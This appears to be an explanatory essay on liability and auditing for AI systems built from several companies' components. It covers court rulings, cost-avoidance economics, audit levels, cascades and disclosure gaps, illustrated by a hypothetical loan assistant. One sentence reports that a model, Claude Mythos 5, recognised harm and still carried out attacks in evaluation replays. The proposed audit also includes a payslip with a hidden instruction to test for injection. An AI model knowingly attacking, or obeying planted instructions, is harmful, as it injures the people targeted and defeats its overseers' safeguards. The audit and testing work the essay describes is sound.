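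In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. Google had argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust such text and can check it. According to Schneier, the court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google’s business activities". Schneier welcomes the ruling and estimates that Google may produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of 10% and five trillion searches a year. This estimate assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number must be lower. Google makes both the model and the product, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between two companies.

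Two American cases went further up the supply chain. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued Workday for discrimination, saying that employers using its screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed part of the hiring decision to its software. In 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. By the same reasoning, an integrator such as C could face a direct claim if its product rejected people on a bank's behalf, even though only the bank's name was on the letter.

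*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the same problem for a model's supplier. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She argued that Google had supplied a component of the product and helped to integrate it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed this claim and the main product liability claims to proceed. Under American law, a component maker can be liable if its component is defective or if it took a substantial part in building that component into a defective product. The companies settled with Garcia in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

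If other courts adopted that test, A would face much less risk of liability by selling the same model to every customer than by sending engineers to help C build the loan assistant. The test makes sense because a company that helps design a product knows more about it. But it could also discourage suppliers from giving integrators the help they need to build a safe product.

Courts have shown little patience with defendants who blame AI, and a California statute now limits that defense. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct wasn't the cause or that another company was at fault. In the loan example, C couldn't defend itself by saying that the AI decided, but it could still argue that D was at fault.

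Several US senators from both parties want federal law to go further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they want both makers and users to face civil and criminal liability for advanced models that people misuse or that carry out cyberattacks. Criminal liability would be a large step because it usually requires proof of what somebody knew or intended, and knowledge is often spread across a supply chain.

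### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists of law have a simple proposal for dividing responsibility. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take precautions whenever they are worth taking. A well-known American formula for negligence compares the burden B of a precaution with the probability P of the harm multiplied by the loss L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

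B < P × L

In the earlier example, each rebuild of C's index had a 2% chance of causing losses of €200,000, so the expected loss (P × L) was €4,000. C could prevent the fault with a test that cost €500. D could also prevent the losses by paying staff to check every refusal, but checking 2,000 refusals at €5 each would cost €10,000, which is more than the expected loss. C should therefore bear the cost of this fault. A should bear the cost of the bias that twenty banks inherit from its model.

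The choice of who is liable affects which precautions companies take. It would matter less if the companies could bargain freely and knew everything relevant, because D could then pay C €1,000 for the test and both would be better off. But D doesn't know that C is rebuilding the index, and the applicant isn't part of the negotiation.

The principle is hard to turn into a rule because the party that could have avoided a failure at the lowest cost depends on the fault, and nobody knows which party that is until someone has traced the failure. Legislators therefore tend to set a default for who is responsible.

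The law could hold the deployer responsible by default. Schneier argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that a company shouldn't escape liability by replacing a human writer, lawyer or doctor with a machine. This rule discourages deployers from using AI where it isn't good enough. But unless the deployer can recover the money from the model's developer, the developer has little reason to fix a defect that only it can repair. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important legal gaps remain, especially for model developers.

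If the model's provider were liable for everything, liability would fall on the company with the most technical knowledge and usually the most money. But A doesn't know what every customer will build, and it couldn't have prevented the March rebuild. The Commission accepts a version of this argument, saying that a provider can't reasonably foresee how major retraining by others will change a model's risks. A provider that had to pay for every customer's mistakes would probably raise its prices, exclude risky but useful applications such as medicine, or refuse to serve small integrators. C and D would also have less reason to be careful.

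Integrators such as C can often prevent failures most cheaply, since many failures arise where they join the components, but they may be unable to pay damages. Suppose C has only €20,000 in assets and no insurance. It can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss from a faulty rebuild is 2% of €20,000, or €400. The test costs €500, so C would save money by skipping it even if the law made it fully liable. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the insurer required the test or charged more without it.

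Joint liability handles most of these objections better than any single default. The injured person can claim from any liable company that can pay, and the companies have an incentive to find out who could have prevented the harm. It still encourages claims against the richest company in the chain, which may have to pay for an insolvent partner's mistake. It also works only if the companies' contracts and records let them trace the fault and recover the money afterwards.

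## What should auditors examine, and what access do they need?

Liability rules take effect after someone has been harmed. An *audit*, a structured examination against stated criteria by someone other than the builders, can reveal a fault before then. Auditors of a composed system must choose what to examine, and that choice determines which faults they can find and whose cooperation they need.

Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, propose audits at three levels.

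| Audit | What auditors examine | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | How the model's developer makes decisions, manages risk and assigns responsibility | Staff, premises, internal documents and training data |
| Model | How well the model performs, copes with unexpected input, keeps its training data private and avoids falsehoods | The model's parameters and training data |
| Application | Whether a finished product is lawful, suits its purpose and treats people acceptably | Often only inputs, outputs and public documents |

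Results at each level should inform the others. If a model auditor reported that A's model handled tables badly, for example, an application auditor would check whether C had allowed for that. Problems found in the finished product would be reported to A, and a governance auditor would check that A had a process for acting on them.

However, this scheme requires governance audits only of companies that develop models. In the loan assistant example, nobody would examine C's procedures, under which an untested index went into service in March. Mökander and colleagues considered auditing downstream developers too, but thought this would be difficult because so many companies build on language models. A regulator could make it easier by auditing only those whose products are high-risk, such as systems that decide on loans.

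An application audit can also come too early. If D had commissioned one in February, the assistant could have passed, because the faulty index didn't exist yet. Mökander and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of finished products, partly because some models keep learning after release. In the loan example, the software around the model changed even though the model learned nothing new.

### Is safety a property of the model?

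Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay for the newsletter AI Snake Oil, that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety from a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email leads the recipient to a malicious website or attachment. The email itself may contain only an urgent deadline and a link, like many ordinary work messages. The model has no access to the website, so it could reliably refuse all phishing only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences outside the model, for instance in software that scans incoming mail.

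McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally assess a system such as a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on the safety of large language models, by contrast, typically concerns dangers that don't depend on one application, such as instructions for making bombs.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and say their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as images of child sexual abuse, are harmful however they are used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

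The attacks by Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 are another exception. In the UK AISI replays, the model often recognised the harm when asked and still attacked, so it didn't lack context. An auditor can test for that tendency before anyone builds a product on the model.

Auditing models also avoids a lot of repetition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the 30 widely used agents it studied relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. If 1,000 products use three models, auditors can look for a danger common to all the products by examining just the three models. They could also use matched applications to find the slight bias against non-native speakers that no single bank could detect.

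Auditors would still need to check the result in each important product, because someone who tested A's model with a standard prompt wouldn't know how C's prompt affected the bias.

### Component and stakeholder cascades

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that model audits and application audits both leave out what happens in between. They define a *cascade* as the process in which components affect one another through a series of inputs and outputs, so that their effects accumulate. One component may strengthen, weaken or cancel another's effect.

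The paper illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. An outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis. The company's server then sends a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply, and the employer receives a formal report about ordinary stress. The language model's reply was appropriate for a crisis plan, and the database returned genuine messages. Even the outside service might have classified the original sentence correctly if it had received nothing else.

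This is a *component cascade*. Neumann and Singh list five kinds of change that components can make to data or a model's behaviour, and the loan assistant includes all five. The index adds information, C's prompt changes how the model behaves, the applicant's file tailors the result to her, B's filter blocks unsuitable text, and a template formats the letter. An auditor who varies these components one at a time will miss effects that appear only when two of them change together.

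In a *stakeholder cascade*, the changes come from different companies. Suppose A's standing instructions call for caution about financial commitments, as in the earlier example, C's prompt tells the model to apply the bank's policy strictly, and a manager at D chooses a setting for short letters. An applicant with an unusual case might then get a curt refusal that doesn't mention her right to object. Each instruction is reasonable, but no company has seen all three. To determine who should fix the problem, an auditor has to find out what each company contributed.

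The refused loan shows why neither of the usual audits is enough. A model auditor would give A's model various lending rules, find that it applied each one correctly, and pass it. An application auditor would test the assistant with invented applicants who had held their jobs for different lengths of time. This would reveal the two-year rule, but not whether it came from the index, C's prompt or A's standing instructions. Neumann and Singh note that the software around an open model can still be hidden, so publishing the model's parameters wouldn't help.

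The paper makes a conceptual argument and briefly surveys the literature. It suggests research directions, such as tracing how data changes at each interface, but doesn't test an audit method or measure how often cascades cause harm. It also says that unintended failures become "inevitable" when components interact in ways nobody can observe, but its evidence doesn't establish this. The experiment in which approval rates changed with the order of four reviewers is better evidence that such interactions can affect real decisions.

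### An audit of the loan assistant

An auditor of the loan assistant could begin with 200 invented applicants whose correct outcomes D's staff had worked out from the current policy. The set should include people just above and just below each limit, pairs of applications that differ only in how fluent the English is, and a payslip with a hidden instruction. Running all 200 through the finished product would reveal wrong decisions. The auditor would then give the pairs directly to A's model to see whether any difference in treatment came from the model or from something C had added.

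To explain the wrong decisions, the auditor has to change the system.

| Change | What the auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| Swap the March index for the previous build | Whether the rebuild caused the refusals |
| Swap the retrieved rule for the current one | Whether the model applies the right rule when it has it |
| Swap A's model for another version | Whether the decisions depend on one version |
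| Remove the retrieved policy altogether | Whether the model reports that it has no policy or invents one |
| Remove B's filter | Whether the filter blocks some applicants' letters more than others' |
| Reverse the order of the passages in the prompt | Whether the decision depends on which passage comes first |

A fixed chain with one language model has little else to reorder. If C had used several models as reviewers, the auditor would also need to vary which one went first. The auditor could also compute the closure described earlier to check whether two tool permissions that are harmless separately are dangerous together.

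Some changes have to be made in pairs. Neumann and Singh give no measure of a cascade, but statisticians have a standard one for two changes, the *interaction effect*. Let y₀₀ be the share of correct decisions in the original system, y₁₀ the share after the first change alone, y₀₁ the share after the second alone, and y₁₁ the share after both. The interaction effect is

(y₁₁ − y₁₀) − (y₀₁ − y₀₀)

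The interaction effect between two changes is zero if the second has the same effect with or without the first. Suppose the assistant gets 70% of decisions right with the faulty March index. Restoring the previous index raises accuracy to 95%, while installing a newer model instead raises it to 72%. Making both changes raises it to only 85%, perhaps because the newer model misreads the older index's layout. The interaction effect is (85 − 95) − (72 − 70) = −12 points. The newer model did slightly better when the auditor tested it with the faulty index, but it would make the repaired system worse.

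These tests needn't cost much to run. If the auditor can change five things, there are 16 versions with at most two changes: the original, five with one change and ten with two. Running 200 applicants through each version five times, to allow for chance, takes 16,000 runs, which would cost €800 at 5 cents a run. The auditor's time would cost far more. The auditor would also need the companies' help to make some of the changes and to get the records that explain the results.

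| Company | Records to demand | What it might withhold, and why | What the auditor could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (language model) | Exact version, dates of changes, standing instructions, results of bias tests | Parameters, training data and hidden reasoning, as trade secrets or for security | Test the model from outside with matched applications |
| B (content filter) | Version, settings and every verdict | The filter's rules, because people could use them to evade it | Submit test letters |
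| C (integrator) | Full traces, prompts, index builds, change log and test results | Prompts and code, as trade secrets | Inspect them at C's offices |
| D (bank) | Dated policies, loan outcomes, complaints, and who reads the letters | Applicants' files, for privacy | Use invented applicants and group totals |

C's records are the hardest to replace. An auditor can get evidence about A's model and B's filter by testing them from outside, though this is slower than inside access. But without C's records, nobody can establish which index build answered a particular query in March. In the earlier benchmark, GPT-4o also found the step at fault much more often when it had full traces. The contract between C and D should therefore require C to keep these records and show them to an auditor.

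### What companies disclose

Public documents contain little of what auditors should examine. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators, each a piece of information a developer could disclose. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14.

The average was 58 in 2024, but that comparison exaggerates the decline because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and assessed a different group of companies. Other changes are clearer signs of growing secrecy. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computation and energy it used for training. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to prepare a report, down from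 74% the year before.

Many developers publish test results, but few publish what an auditor would need to check them.

| Information | Developers that disclose it |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 of 13 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 of 13 |
| Which other models the model derives from | 7 of 13 |
| Results, at release, of risk tests run beforehand | 4 of 13 |
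| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 of 13 |

At least six developers, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no procedure for numbering and retiring model versions. Without this information, an integrator such as C could struggle to tell whether its provider had changed the model.

Developers scored only 25% on average on the index for information about how much people use their models and for what, and 29% for information about who uses them and in which products. Some may not have this information. For example, IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, disclosed that they lacked usage information from deployers. The index often gives a point to a developer that admits it lacks information and names the company that has it. This is a fair way to score honesty, but it means auditors can't assume that a high-scoring developer has disclosed how people use its model.

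IBM's result shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM may have had less to lose than its rivals, since it put the cost of building its model at about $10 million, a small sum in this industry.

Finished products are harder still to assess. The AI Agent Index recorded the public information about 30 agents at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information about each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact, and found nothing in 135 of the 240 cases. The gaps were largest for business products, the category closest to the loan assistant, where 66% of the information was missing. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about external testing.

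Only four agents had their own *system card*, a document describing the developer's tests of the agent and their results. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that also make the underlying model. Most other builders had, at best, documents about another company's model. Staufer and colleagues warn that such documents may give buyers and regulators false assurance, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

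Missing information doesn't prove that a company did no testing. The researchers used public sources and asked the companies for corrections, but received substantive comments about only four agents. They also left out products made for one field, such as lending, so the 66% isn't an estimate for bank software.

### Lists of components

A *bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of a product's components, their versions and their suppliers. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used package, a company can search these lists for every product that contains it. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets, so C could already use either one to describe much of the loan assistant.

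Even when a format exists, companies may not use it or publish the results. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has no indicator for a complete list of components. Its closest indicator covers which models a developer's model derives from, and six of the 13 developers didn't answer adequately.

The component list also needs enough detail to show changes. A list that contained only "policy index" wouldn't have changed in March. It would need the build number, the date, the embedding model, and the hash and status of every policy file. Even then, it would show only what the assistant contained, not how the parts interacted. For a tool loop, an auditor would need a list of the permitted services and traces of the ones the model used.

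### Whom the new audits reach

Outside auditors gained more access to the largest AI companies in 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

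Anthropic and OpenAI make finished products as well as models, so assessors could examine composed systems such as ChatGPT or Claude Code if the scope allowed it. But each company can grant access only to what it controls. An assessor with access to A would learn a lot about its model and its testing, but would have no right to inspect C's index or D's lending.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have those standards to check against. The commitments don't cover other companies that build on the six companies' models.

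Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. The audits begin in 2028. The requirement would cover A if A were large enough, but not C or D, because neither trains such a model.

All four arrangements therefore concern governance and models, and none requires an audit of the loan assistant. An older law mentioned by Mökander and colleagues, New York City's Local Law 144, does require independent audits of finished products, but only where companies use AI to inform employment decisions. Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a credit assessment system will check its own compliance, so D would probably have to vouch for an index it can't see.

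Who chooses the auditor also matters. Mökander and colleagues note that private auditors depend on good relations with the companies that pay them, which increases the risk of collusion. A government agency would be more independent but might be slower. They also consider industry bodies, nonprofits and international organisations, but don't recommend one type of auditor because institutions differ between countries and sectors. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, so the standards due in January will be very important.

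### Access, secrecy and privacy

Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Neumann and Singh accept that publishing the instructions that keep a model safe could help attackers write prompts that defeat them. Traces from the loan assistant contain people's incomes and debts, and C's competitors would like to read its prompts. But these are mostly reasons not to publish the material, and an auditor can examine it in confidence. Mökander and colleagues expect governance auditors to sign confidentiality agreements, give a full report to the developer's management, and prepare selected findings for regulators and for companies that build on the model.

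When auditors see evidence in confidence, outsiders must take more on trust. When METR assessed in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR's staff had seen that evidence, so their conclusions deserve more weight than a company's own statement, but readers can't check the reasoning. A useful minimum would be for every audit report to state what the auditors asked for, what they didn't get, and whether the redactions would change a reader's view of the conclusion.

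Companies also sometimes claim more secrecy than they need. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 developers described how they protect their models' parameters from theft. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. A general description of a defence can inform customers without showing a thief how to get past it.

The criteria for an audit should be public even when the evidence isn't. In August 2026, the White House reviewed its model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies but didn't release it to the public (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today*). Hiding individual test questions can be justified, since developers could train their models to pass them. But if the criteria are hidden too, outsiders can't tell what passing the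 evaluation means.

Privacy is often easier to protect than trade secrets. An auditor can find the dropped field by testing with invented applicants, which exposes no real person's data. Learning whether the assistant treats real groups differently requires D's actual results, but totals may be enough. D could report the number of approvals in each group with differential privacy, adding random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε approvals. With ε = 1, that is about 1.4 approvals, or 0.3 percentage points in a group of 500. If 80% of the group gets a loan, the approval rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points from chance alone, so the added noise would hardly affect the auditor's conclusion. D would still need to know which applicants belong to which group, and banks seldom ask people whether they are native speakers.
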